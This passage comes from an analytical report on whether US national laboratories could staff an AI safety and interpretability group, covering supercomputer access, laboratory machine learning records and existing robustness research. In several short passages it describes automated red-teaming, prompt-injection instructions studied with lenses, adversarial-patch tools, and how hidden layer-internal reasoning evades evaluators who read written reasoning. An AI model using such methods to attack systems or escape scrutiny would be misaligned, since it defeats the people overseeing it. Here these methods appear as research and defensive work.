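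The Intel team also trained a model with 220 billion weights on almost a tenth of Aurora, at about 90 percent of the efficiency of a small run, though it stopped training after 100 billion tokens. Aurora can evidently train large models, but people elsewhere had already made many of the research decisions. Intel borrowed its training recipe from the Allen Institute, and Argonne adapted the design of Llama 3.

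### Waiting in the queue

On most supercomputers, researchers submit a job and wait for the scheduler to start it. Frontier's rules have favored large jobs, because DOE built the machine for calculations too large for other computers. A job on fewer than 92 of its more than 9,000 nodes could run for at most two hours, while one on 184 or more could run for twelve. An interpretability researcher who needed one node for ten hours would have to save their progress and resubmit the job four times.

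Queue time matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Twenty one-hour experiments run one after another take 20 hours with immediate access, but 140 hours if each waits six hours in the queue. If the researcher can plan all 20 in advance and submit them together, the queue may add only six hours in total.

Machine learning teams usually begin with small experiments. In *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a team using supercomputers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a Defense Department research center, started with a small model on one processor. It moved to 256 processors only for the full dataset and a model three times as large. A queue that favors big jobs slows the early stage, when researchers make most of their choices.

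A good way for HPC engineers to work with rationed processors is to run many short trials within one reservation. Dash and colleagues reserved 128 nodes and divided them among trials of up to 16 nodes and 20 minutes each. A program chose the settings for each new trial from the results so far. This works when a program can score the results, but less well when a scientist has to read a model's answers and think about them overnight. AI companies also ration their processors, but their clusters are set up for this kind of work.

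### Rules on software

Users of a shared supercomputer don't have administrator rights, because one user's mistake could expose everyone's data. They can normally install Python packages in their own directories, but they often need a substitute for Docker, the usual tool for packaging software with everything it needs. The nodes that do the calculations may have restricted internet access, so a script that downloads a model when it starts can fail. At an open-science laboratory, an experienced engineer can solve these problems in an afternoon.

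Classified machines are much more restrictive. El Capitan has no connection to the public internet, and staff have to bring in each new package or model through an approved transfer. An interpretability group that tried several new tools a month would lose a lot of time there, which is another reason to use Tuolumne, Livermore's unclassified machine.

Rules about where a model comes from could matter more than rules about packages. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so a laboratory that banned those models would limit what the group could study. Argonne had no such ban in September 2025, when Thakur's list of about 30 models available to its researchers included several from Alibaba's Qwen family.

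### Faster access and new machines

Some laboratories have made short experiments easier to run. Berkeley's Perlmutter supercomputer has an interactive queue that gives researchers up to four nodes for four hours, usually within minutes of a request. That is enough for most of the experiment on lying described above.

Argonne keeps popular models loaded on dedicated nodes, so its researchers can query them without waiting in a queue. Thakur reported that the service had received more than 8.7 million requests by September 2025. Like a company's paid API, it returns text. An evaluator could use it to test how models behave, but an interpretability researcher would still need direct access to the processors to record what happens inside a model.

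DOE is also adding machines designed for AI. Oak Ridge's Lux, the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, began operating in November 2026 with AMD chips, for work ranging from fusion to weather prediction (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). In July 2026, Argonne was looking for partners for a center that would have 100,000 graphics processors and be financed largely by private investors, according to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026).

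A safety group might gain more from its own small cluster. Sixty-four recent Nvidia processors cost perhaps $3 million, less than the ten-person group would cost for a year at laboratory pay. The group would then not have to wait in the queue or adapt software to AMD or Intel chips.

### Can laboratory engineers retrain?

Most of the skills that laboratory engineers lack can be taught. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) taught a course on training language models to people who knew high-performance computing but might never have trained a language model at scale. The lecturers used lessons from training runs on Aurora and Polaris, an older Nvidia-based machine. ARENA, a London program lasting about five weeks, teaches the basics of interpretability and reinforcement learning to people who can already code. AI coding agents may shorten this training further.

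Laboratories are also used to hiring people from one field and training them in another. Computing staff at the weapons laboratories come from mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences as well as computer science, and the National Academies note that new staff take a long time to build the necessary mix of expertise. An HPC engineer who joined a safety group could probably do useful work within three to six months.

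Choosing good experiments takes longer to learn because researchers write down so little of how they do it. Tunstall says in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter in training a language model never appear in the final paper. Someone inside a strong group also sees the failed experiments and hears why a senior colleague dropped an idea.

This problem is worse in interpretability than in training. An engineer who changes a training run can see within hours whether the model's error fell, but a scientist who finds a pattern that seems to track lying may not discover for months that it responds to something else. Even strong groups can misjudge a method. DeepMind, for example, got disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

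This kind of learning also happens outside the largest companies. According to the podcast Interconnects, a small team working on language models at the Allen Institute had a training run fail on a 70-billion-weight model in early 2024, then worked on stability and produced models competitive with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he led OpenAI's 2020 study of how language models improve with size, and he later co-founded Anthropic. He worked on that study with experienced machine learning researchers, so his example suggests only that retraining can work for people who have good colleagues to learn from.

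Nobody seems to have measured how long an HPC engineer takes to become a good interpretability researcher. A laboratory could get some idea from a small trial in which interested staff spend a month reproducing a published result on an open model and then each propose the next experiment. The reproduction would test their engineering, and an experienced outside researcher could judge the proposals.

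## Has laboratory machine learning matched the best elsewhere?

Laboratory teams are very good at running neural networks on tens of thousands of processors at once. They have seldom matched the leading companies and universities at inventing learning methods, and no laboratory has trained a leading general-purpose language model. Their strongest machine learning work, on weather forecasting, chemistry and one unusual language model, came from partnerships, and the partners usually supplied most of the machine learning ideas.

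### What the Gordon Bell Prize rewards

The laboratories' best-known AI successes were entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, has awarded since 1987. The prize is meant to track progress in parallel computing, with an emphasis on uses in science, engineering and data analysis, according to *Awards*, a page from SC26, the conference that hosts the ceremony. The committee may reward speed, efficient use of more processors, or a shorter time to an answer, according to HPCwire's *Presenting the Finalists for the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize* (2024). The scientific problem must be important, but a team doesn't have to show that its model predicts better than a rival's.

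Referees at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS expect a comparison with the best existing methods on the same test data, and they welcome a method that needs eight processors as much as one that needs 8,000. The Gordon Bell Prize has almost the opposite priorities, and in 2018 a team won it with a neural network that somebody else had designed.

The table lists the main AI winners and finalists with laboratory authors. Speeds are the highest sustained figures each team reported, in exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second). The teams did much of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, so the speeds are not comparable with those of 64-bit simulations.

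| Project | Laboratories | Task | Machine | Exaflops | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate images, 2018 | Berkeley, Oak Ridge | Find storms in climate simulations | Summit | 1.0 | Shared the prize |
| Molecular dynamics, 2020 | Berkeley | Simulate the motion of atoms | Summit | 0.28 | Won |
| GenSLMs, 2022 | Argonne | Track how the COVID-19 virus evolves | Polaris and others | 0.12 | Won a special COVID-19 prize |
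| MProt-DPO, 2024 | Argonne | Design proteins | Aurora and others | 4.1 | Finalist |
| ORBIT, 2024 | Oak Ridge | Predict weather and climate | Frontier | 1.6 | Climate prize finalist |
| ORBIT-2, 2025 | Oak Ridge | Add detail to coarse weather maps | Frontier | 4.1 | Finalist |
| AERIS, 2025 | Argonne | Forecast the weather | Aurora | 10.2 | Climate prize finalist |

### The three winners

The 2018 team from Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Nvidia taught a network to mark which pixels of a simulated weather map belonged to a tropical cyclone or an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air. The team modified Google's DeepLabv3+ network and trained it on 27,360 processors of Summit, then Oak Ridge's largest machine, at 91 percent of ideal efficiency. The network's markings overlapped with the reference markings by 73 percent, but a rule-based program had produced the reference markings, so the score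 mostly measures how well the network imitated those rules. The team's achievement was keeping so many processors supplied with data and synchronized.

The 2020 prize went to better machine learning, though little of it came from a national laboratory. Chemists can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, but this takes so much computing that most such simulations had been limited to a few thousand atoms. Researchers at Princeton and in Beijing had trained a neural network on a sample of these calculations to predict the forces. The prize-winning team made the method fast enough on Summit, a supercomputer provided by Oak Ridge, to follow more than 100 million atoms for over a nanosecond of simulated time per day. One of the team's eight members, the mathematician Lin Lin, worked at Berkeley Lab and was also a professor at the University of California, Berkeley.

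Argonne led the GenSLMs project, whose partners included the University of Chicago, Nvidia and the chip company Cerebras. The team trained language models of up to 25 billion weights on 110 million gene sequences, mostly from bacteria, then adapted models to 1.5 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus. The adapted models could distinguish the more dangerous variants. GenSLMs were among the largest biological language models of their time, and Argonne staff did much of the scientific work as well as the engineering. However, biologists made far wider use of Meta's ESM-2, a protein model from the same year with at most 15 billion weights.

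### Finalists and winners since 2024

MProt-DPO is the entry most directly connected to alignment methods. Argonne and its partners trained models of 3.5 billion and 7 billion weights to propose protein sequences, scored the proposals by computer and used the scores to improve the models. They did the last step with direct preference optimization, which Stanford researchers published in 2023 as a way to train a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers without building a separate rating model. So some Argonne staff have practical experience of post-training, although scoring a protein is more clear-cut than judging whether a chatbot's answer is honest.

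Another 2024 finalist, AxoNN, was closer still to AI safety but had no laboratory authors. According to HPCwire, its authors were from the University of Maryland, a Max Planck institute in Germany and the University of California, Berkeley. The team wrote software for training very large language models and used it on Frontier to study how models of up to 405 billion weights memorize their training data. The laboratories contributed only computing time, on two of the three supercomputers the team used.

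Neither of these language model projects won. The 2024 prize went to a simulation of molecules on Frontier, according to The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell Prize*. In 2025 a team from Livermore, the University of Texas at Austin and other institutions won with a tsunami forecasting system that combines statistical inference with a physical model of the ocean (NERSC, 2025). That year's climate prize went to a simulation of the whole Earth system at a resolution of one kilometer, ahead of AERIS (SC Conference, *sc25 history*, 2026). Only one of the four finalists that Argonne had supported in 2025 was an AI model, according to ALCF's *Argonne researchers and supercomputers contribute to four projects*.

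Ten researchers at Chinese institutions won the main Gordon Bell Prize in November 2026, according to *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* (Swayne, 2026). They simulated the electrons in a metal cluster that helps an enzyme turn nitrogen into ammonia, and reached 1.456 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic on 20,480 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围* (赵, 2026) reports that China also had a finalist for the 2026 climate prize, a conventional weather model called SD3 that ran on 24,576 Chinese-made accelerators. A laboratory can no longer assume that having some of the world's largest computers will put it ahead in this competition.

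### Weather models on shared tests

Weather forecasting allows a fairer comparison because most groups train on the same data set, ERA5, and test on years they have held back. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

FourCastNet, from February 2022, was the first neural network to forecast global weather at the full resolution of the ERA5 dataset, a grid of about 25 kilometers. It produced a week's forecast in under two seconds. Two of its thirteen authors were at Berkeley Lab, and most of the others worked at Nvidia or universities. Its central idea, treating the atmosphere as a combination of waves, came from researchers at Caltech and Nvidia. Berkeley Lab also contributed engineering and time on the Perlmutter supercomputer.

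FourCastNet soon fell behind. A standard test of weather models is to predict, five days ahead, the height at which air pressure falls to about half its value at sea level. In Huawei's comparison of published results, FourCastNet's typical error was about 47 meters, compared with 34 for the European Centre's physics model and 30 for Huawei's own Pangu-Weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, first described in December 2022, then beat Pangu-Weather on 99 percent of 252 measures. GraphCast had only 37 million weights, and DeepMind trained it on 32 chips in about four weeks.

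The largest version of Oak Ridge's ORBIT has 113 billion weights, about 3,000 times as many as GraphCast. The team based ORBIT on ClimaX, a model from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, and showed that it could train ORBIT across 49,152 processors. Training at that scale is a remarkable feat of engineering, and ORBIT was meant for climate as well as daily weather. But the European Centre's first AI forecasting model used the same general type of network as GraphCast, so GraphCast had more influence on how forecasters work.

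Oak Ridge built ORBIT-2 with Nvidia, according to AI Magazine's *The Gordon Bell Prize Winners Using Nvidia Supercomputers*. The model turns a coarse map of rainfall, for example, into one with detail down to 7 kilometers. E3SM's *Best Paper Award at SC25* reports that its maps accounted for 98 to 99 percent of the variation in the reference data. Part of that score is easy to achieve because the coarse map already shows where the weather is wet or warm. The ORBIT-2 paper also won the best paper award at the 2025 supercomputing conference, where referees give a lot of weight to performance at scale.

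Among laboratory-led models, AERIS came closest to DeepMind's. It generates many possible forecasts, which lets forecasters estimate the chance of a storm. Its developers found it more accurate than the European Centre's set of physics-based forecasts, and its runs stayed stable for 90 days. Argonne's *Two images from Gordon Bell finalists* credits the way the team split the model among processors with making training at this size possible. DeepMind's GenCast had already beaten the same European forecasts on 97 percent of 1,320 measures, in work first posted in December 2023, almost two years earlier. Training it took about five days on 32 chips. By November 2025, DeepMind had released a successor that was better than its previous model on nearly every measure.

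Joint work has done better on accuracy. Stormer, which UCLA led with several Argonne coauthors, matched leading models for the first week and beat them after that, with far less computing. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2024. Stormer worked on a much coarser grid and averaged several forecasts, which lowers errors but blurs storms, so the comparison makes it look slightly better than it is. In 2025 Nvidia and two Berkeley researchers described FourCastNet 3, which was about as accurate as GenCast and eight times faster.

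Berkeley has also used these models for science that a company might not have pursued. Ankur Mahesh and colleagues chose to study heat waves too rare to appear in the usual set of about 50 versions of a forecast. Using a network design from Nvidia, they generated 7,424 versions of each forecast for the summer of 2023.

### A language model that repeats its own layers

An ordinary language model passes text through a fixed stack of layers. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues described a model that can repeat the middle layers. The text goes through two layers, then through a block of four as many times as the user chooses, and then through two more. This lets the model use more computation on a hard question without writing out its reasoning. During training, the number of repeats varied at random around an average of 32.

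The team trained the model, which has 3.5 billion weights, on 800 billion tokens, using 4,096 of Frontier's processors in 21 sessions of up to twelve hours. Two earlier attempts had failed. In one, the model's internal state became almost the same for every word. In the other, the model learned to ignore the repeated block. The team had to recognize both failures from early measurements and change the design, which takes judgment that a speed test doesn't require.

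The table compares it with two models from the Allen Institute for AI. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent-depth model, 32 repeats | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 28% | 31% |
| OLMo 7B, July 2024 version | 7 billion | 2.75 trillion | 29% | about 50% |
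| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 67% | 61% |

In mathematics, the looped model equaled a model twice its size that was trained on more than three times as much text. With only one repeat, it solved almost none of the same problems, so the looping clearly helped. Its general knowledge was poor, and the better open models were preferable even in early 2025. The paper contributed a method, and NeurIPS accepted the paper that year.

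Geiping works in Tübingen, Germany. Most of the other authors were at the University of Maryland, where Tom Goldstein's group had studied small looping networks since 2021. Two of the nine, Brian Bartoldson and Bhavya Kailkhura, were at Livermore, and Oak Ridge provided time on Frontier through INCITE. The core idea therefore came mainly from the universities, but Livermore employed machine learning researchers whom a strong academic group wanted as coauthors.

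The model is also relevant to safety because evaluators often read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and they can't do that when the reasoning happens in repeated layers. The researchers tracked the model's internal state from one repeat to the next. It settled for some words but moved in loops for others, such as numbers in a mathematics problem. They did not establish what the loops mean, which would be a good question for an interpretability group at a laboratory.

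The weapons laboratories have concentrated on adapting language models built elsewhere. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia jointly trained Meta's Llama 3 models further, in sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They used federated training, in which each site keeps its own documents and shares only what its copy of the model has learned. The trial used recent unclassified scientific papers, split evenly among the three sites, and compared three existing software packages. Training speed for the 8-billion-weight model rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 32.

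The laboratories later moved the system to classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained models on proprietary data spread across the three sites. No AI company has comparable data, so the work may be very useful to weapons scientists. The machine learning is competent and starts from Meta's weights. The main difficulty was getting different chips, networks and security rules to work together. Argonne's AuroraGPT remains the laboratories' main attempt to train language models from scratch.

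### The chemistry dataset from Meta and Berkeley Lab

For the Open Molecules 2025 dataset, or OMol25, a company supplied the computing and a national laboratory supplied much of the scientific knowledge, a reversal of the usual roles. The dataset contains more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations of molecules' energies and the forces on their atoms. A neural network trained on them can predict the same quantities thousands of times faster than a new calculation. The molecules contain up to 350 atoms and cover 83 elements, including metals that earlier datasets mostly left out.

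The calculations took about six billion processor-core hours, which Meta ran on spare capacity in its data centers. Perlmutter has about 393,000 cores in its nodes without graphics processors, so the same work there would have taken:

6,000,000,000 ÷ 393,000 ≈ 15,300 hours, or about 21 months.

No other scientist could have used those nodes during that time. Samuel Blau, a chemist at Berkeley Lab, led the project jointly with Meta researchers. The wider team came from six universities, another company and Los Alamos. They chose molecules that matter for batteries, drugs and catalysts, and wrote tests of whether a trained model gets the chemistry right, such as whether it correctly predicts the energy needed to bend a molecule out of shape.

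Meta then trained the best-known models on the data, including UMA, a single model for molecules, crystals and catalysts. Work on the laboratories' own machines still tends to emphasize scale. *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data* (2026), for example, reports that training a model of atoms sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, up to 2,048 on Perlmutter, 6,144 on Aurora and 1,024 on Frontier. Chemists can tell from those figures that the model trains quickly, but not whether its predictions are as good as UMA's.

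### Who supplied what

The table shows the main contributors to each project. Some people hold university and laboratory posts at the same time, so the line between the two is less clear than it looks in the table.

| Project | Learning method | Engineering | Computing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate images | Google's network, adapted | Nvidia, Berkeley, Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Berkeley |
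| Molecular dynamics | Princeton, Beijing | UC Berkeley, Beijing | Oak Ridge | The team's own calculations |
| GenSLMs | Argonne and partners | Argonne, Nvidia, Cerebras | Argonne, Nvidia, Cerebras | Public genomes |
| MProt-DPO | Stanford's method, adapted | Argonne and partners | Five machines in the US and Europe | Experiments and simulations |
| ORBIT | Microsoft and UCLA's design, adapted | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Public climate simulations |
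| AERIS | Argonne, from published components | Argonne | Argonne | European Centre |
| FourCastNet | Caltech, Nvidia | Nvidia, Berkeley | Berkeley, Nvidia and others | European Centre |
| Recurrent-depth model | Tübingen, Maryland, Livermore | Tübingen, Maryland | Oak Ridge | Public text and code |
| OMol25 | Meta | Meta, Berkeley | Meta | Berkeley, Meta and partners |

Laboratories appear most often under engineering and computing. Adapting a known method is normal in science, and Google's and Meta's researchers do it too. But DeepMind's weather researchers developed new methods several times in a row, while no laboratory group on this list did so repeatedly. Keeping a team together explains some of the difference. DeepMind kept funding one line of research, whereas Berkeley lost several of its climate and machine learning researchers to Nvidia just as the field began to grow quickly.

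The sample also favors engineering, because the easiest laboratory work to find is work recognized by supercomputing prizes. A clever paper whose experiments used only four processors would not be among the finalists. Laboratory researchers who hold university chairs may be missed because people know them as professors.

### What this means for hiring a safety group

For a group that studies language models, a Gordon Bell finalist would be a good hire as a computing-cluster engineer and probably as a research engineer. Being a finalist is much weaker evidence that someone could be a research lead. For that role, a hiring committee would learn more from papers that compare a new method with strong alternatives on a shared test, or that explain why a promising method failed. At least two laboratory researchers, Kailkhura and Bartoldson, have this kind of experience, but two people at one laboratory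 are too few to staff a program.

Interpretability research seldom needs a machine as large as Aurora. If a laboratory expected its safety group to justify itself by using a whole machine of that size, the researchers would feel pressure to choose the questions that used the most processors. Before accepting the job, an experienced lead would probably want to know whether the laboratory would count a result from eight processors as a success.

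The collaboration on the recurrent-depth model suggests a cheaper way to begin. Access to Frontier attracted a strong university team, whose members could stay at their own institutions and work with Livermore researchers as equals. A laboratory could offer an interpretability professor the same arrangement, with computing time, a few engineers and one or two machine learning researchers as coauthors. Junior laboratory staff would see how an experienced group chooses its experiments, and the laboratory could show the published work to a candidate for the permanent lead.

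## What safety, robustness and interpretability research do the laboratories already do?

Several laboratories study AI safety and security, mostly to make AI reliable for science and defense. Only a few researchers, mainly at Livermore (LLNL), Pacific Northwest (PNNL) and Argonne, study how language models work internally or how to train them to behave well. By a rough count, at least three papers on the internals of language models in 2025 had an author from one of the 17 laboratories, compared with at least six from Anthropic and five from one university group.

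### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Laboratory web pages use words such as "trustworthy", "safe" and "explainable" for work with four quite different aims.

A physicist may want to know why a neural network predicts that a certain nucleus is stable. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) defines an interpretable model as one whose parts have a meaning in the system the model describes. An ordinary network that predicts the binding energies of nuclei is not interpretable by this definition, because its weights don't correspond to physical constants or processes.

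A robust classifier that looks for ships in satellite images should still find them when someone has altered a few pixels to fool it.

Testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen or a bomb requires experts who know the right answers.

A public AI safety group would work on understanding or aligning general-purpose models, for example by finding out what happens inside a language model when it deceives a user.

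Skills transfer better between some of these aims than others. Researchers who have spent years training image classifiers to resist attacks know much of what it takes to study why chatbots break their own rules. Explaining a nuclear physics model's predictions relies heavily on knowing the physics, but there is no comparable theory to check a chatbot against.

### Livermore's work on robustness

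Livermore probably has the best people for a safety group to build on. Bhavya Kailkhura, who grew up in India and took a doctorate at Syracuse University, came as an intern in 2015, returned as a postdoc and joined the permanent staff in 2018, according to LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*. He now leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" area of the laboratory's Data Science Institute. LLNL's *Bhavya Kailkhura profile* lists machine learning safety and alignment among his interests and mentions several federally funded projects on robustness and security. Livermore, a weapons laboratory, thus recruited a foreign student in this field and kept him for years while companies were hiring.

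One reason LLNL funds this research is that many of its applications are "high regret", its term for those where a wrong decision could endanger people or cost a great deal. It has also hosted an AI safety workshop for other laboratories, universities and companies. When the robustness group first presented papers at AAAI, a large AI conference, one member called the group "our small team", according to LLNL.

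Its best-known safety paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), is about an old problem with image classifiers, which is that small changes to a picture can make them misclassify it. By 2024 the best networks correctly classified almost all of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as horses and trucks. They classified only 71 percent correctly if an attacker could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The researchers studied whether larger networks and more data would close this gap.

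The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the software attacks each training image and then teaches the network to give the right label anyway. The team trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million artificial images. Seven versions of image-generating software produced these images, at different levels of quality. The team then fitted a formula to the results. For training images of perfect quality, it is:

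L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the network's loss, a measure of how badly it performs, N is its number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but the loss cannot fall below E.

The team's best network classified 74 percent of the attacked images correctly, three points above the previous record. Another version matched the old record with 20 percent less training computation. But the formula predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 percent, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times the little over 10²¹ used for the best network.

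Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the images that had fooled their network, and estimated that people would also get only about 90 percent of the attacked images right. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The human test was small, so the exact match between the limits for people and the network may be partly luck. The finding that the benchmark contained wrong answers is more certain, because anyone can check it by looking at the pictures.

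Livermore paid for the study with LDRD money, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it. Within months, Sajjad Amini and colleagues added a filtering step to Livermore's network and raised the record to about 75 percent. Researchers still cite the study, for example in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), whose title indicates that the problem remains unsolved.

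### Livermore's work on language models

Since 2024 the same people have published more on language models. LLNL reports that Kailkhura coauthored two papers on the trustworthiness of these models at that year's ICML. One was TrustLLM, a set of tests with about 70 authors from many institutions. The other found that, when compressing a model to save memory, storing each weight in fewer bits usually harmed trustworthiness less than deleting weights.

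*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) is closer to alignment. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and other Livermore staff wrote it with researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and NeurIPS accepted it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model generates a batch of answers, software scores them, and the model then learns from them, so many processors stand idle while they wait for the next stage. The paper's method uses some processors to generate answers while others train the model, so the training step must handle answers from a slightly older version of the model.

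The team tried this on mathematics problems, on human preferences of the kind used to train InstructGPT, and on automated red-teaming, in which one model learns to find prompts that make another misbehave. The attacking model often finds one trick and repeats it, which teaches researchers little about other weaknesses. The models had at most about 7 billion weights. The main gain was speed, but the group has now done a kind of post-training that most supercomputing staff have never tried.

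Livermore researchers also helped build the recurrent-depth model, which repeats its layers. That makes them the only laboratory group with recent papers on all three of robustness, post-training and language model design at the main conferences.

### Pacific Northwest's mathematicians

Henry Kvinge trained as a mathematician and now works mostly on AI at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an open-science laboratory. His team has studied whether language models do arithmetic by general rules, as people do. A person who knows that 7 + 3 = 10 also knows that 3 + 7 = 10, but a model may have stored the two facts separately, or may contain the rule without using it to answer. The team looked for such rules, and for anything like a number line, in the models' internal computations. It presented the results at a workshop during ICML in 2025, according to PNNL's *Bridging the Gap* (2026).

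Kvinge told the laboratory's writers that the models often represented mathematical ideas much as people do, but in some places used "really strange approaches". This work fully qualifies as interpretability research on general-purpose models, though workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference.

In *PermuFormer*, Kvinge (2026) trained a much smaller model, similar in style to a language model and with 75 million weights, on 306 tasks involving permutations, which are reorderings of a list. The tasks included combining two permutations and converting between the several notations mathematicians use to write them. Generating the roughly 40 million training examples took half an hour on a MacBook.

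Early versions of the model could not learn some properties that have a one-word answer, such as parity, which is whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. These versions did better on a far more complicated calculation with a long answer. Kvinge suspected that writing a long answer gave the model more steps in which to compute, so for some tasks he trained it to write out an intermediate result first.

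For some tasks, he could then read the answer from the model's internal activity with a simple linear formula as soon as the model had taken in the question. For others, he could do so only after the model had generated several more words. Chatbots also write out intermediate steps, and evaluators want to know when those steps are part of the computation. With a permutation model, unlike a chatbot, a researcher can calculate every correct answer and check exactly when it appears. The findings may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

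Kvinge's work shows how a laboratory can support this research for years without an outside sponsor. A four-year internal program, Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science, paid for the earlier projects. PNNL's *Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science* lists methods for explaining deep learning as part of that program. PNNL's *How Math Reveals the Bleeding Edge of AI* (2025) describes a second internal program that followed, on generative AI. Only a software library that the team is now writing has money from a regular DOE research program.

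In 2022, Kvinge and colleagues Tim Doster and Tegan Emerson also started a research community on geometry and algebra in data science. It held its first independent conference in San Diego in December 2025, timed so that people at NeurIPS could attend. PNNL planned the next one for August 2026 at Northeastern University in Boston.

### Argonne and the University of Chicago

The largest interpretability experiment with laboratory authors appeared in August 2026. A language model builds its prediction of the next word layer by layer. A "lens" is a small added component that translates the model's activity at one point into a list of likely words. If the text is "The capital of France is", a lens might show only common words at an early layer and "Paris" at a later one. Researchers can use lenses to see where in the model an idea first appears.

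Training large numbers of lenses for a large model has taken too much computing power. Earlier lenses covered models of at most 20 billion weights, and each type worked on only one kind of component. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) asked whether lenses could cover every layer of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3.

They made each lens smaller by limiting how much it may change the activity it reads. An ordinary lens has d² + d weights, where d is the width of the model, which is 8,192 for this version of Llama. The new lens has 2dr + d, where r is a number the researchers choose, normally 64:

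- Ordinary lens: 8,192² + 8,192 ≈ 67.1 million weights
- New lens: 2 × 8,192 × 64 + 8,192 ≈ 1.06 million weights

The team trained 482 lenses, six for each of the model's 80 layers plus two more. Together they have about 510 million weights. The same number of ordinary lenses would have about 32 billion, nearly half as many as the model.

A second change saves memory by comparing only the most likely words instead of the whole vocabulary. On GPT-2, a small older model, this cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes but made the lenses somewhat less accurate. Pettyjohn and colleagues also offer a version that samples the remaining words to avoid a systematic error.

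The researchers tried the lenses on three problems, including toxic language and hidden instructions in a prompt meant to take over a model. A behavior was not always easiest to see in the place where changing the activity had the most effect. This matters for safety because a company that installs a detector in one layer can't assume that layer is also the best one to correct.

The authors acknowledge that lenses are purely observational, so they cannot by themselves establish what causes a behavior, and that they are least accurate in the earliest layers. The team also ran the training software on a model with 405 billion weights, but for only eight steps. Like Oak Ridge's ten-step run on Frontier, this shows little more than that the software works at this size. The paper is too recent for others to have built much on it, though the code is public.

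The work used Argonne's computing facility, and three of the six authors have Argonne posts. Two of those three, Kyle Chard and Ian Foster, are also at the University of Chicago. The two lead authors are at Chicago too and list no laboratory post. The work is an example of the joint appointments described earlier, and it is hard to say how much of it to count as Argonne's.

Other Argonne staff have focused on language models as tools for scientists. In March 2026, they published *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, which includes case studies developed with advice from scientists in several fields.

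### Oak Ridge's security center

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) set up its Center for AI Security Research in September 2023. ORNL said the center would address threats already present as governments and industries adopt AI. Its first partners were the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security, according to fornl.info (2023), a site that reprinted the announcement. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* also lists DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, as a partner.

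These partners have shaped what the center studies. ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists satellite imagery, drones, cyber defense, and AI that inspectors might use to detect secret nuclear programs. The center examines whole systems, including hardware and data as well as models.

Its tool Lantern lets an analyst design an attack on an image classifier by hand and see the result quickly. The analyst can restrict the altered patch to one part of the picture, according to CSIAC's *Lantern*, from a Defense Department information center. This is useful because a real attacker may be able to put a sticker on a truck but not change the scene around it. A newer tool, Photon, automates security tests of AI models, including chatbots, and kept 1,920 of Frontier's processors more than 95 percent busy, according to ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*.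 That figure measures how well the engineers used the machine, not how many of the weaknesses found were new.

Edmon Begoli, the center's director, told GovCIO Media & Research that "we still don't fully understand how AI models make decisions". The center mostly responds by attacking models from outside to see how they fail, rather than by doing interpretability research.

Researchers working under Oak Ridge's contract have also tested language models for use in science. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) describes tests of truthfulness, resistance to attack, safety and research ethics. General-purpose company models did better overall than models specialized for science, which were notably weak on safety questions about biological and chemical weapons. A laboratory that trains its own scientific model might therefore end up with one less safe than a commercial chatbot.

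### Los Alamos, Sandia and Berkeley

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, "trustworthy and reliable" AI can mean models of weapons physics. In 2025 the laboratory advertised for senior researchers to join a group called Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence. Applicants had to be recognized experts in at least one of seven areas, including explainable machine learning and testing the robustness of AI systems. The person hired would thus have almost the right background for a safety group, but would receive a Q clearance and work on how far to trust a simulation.

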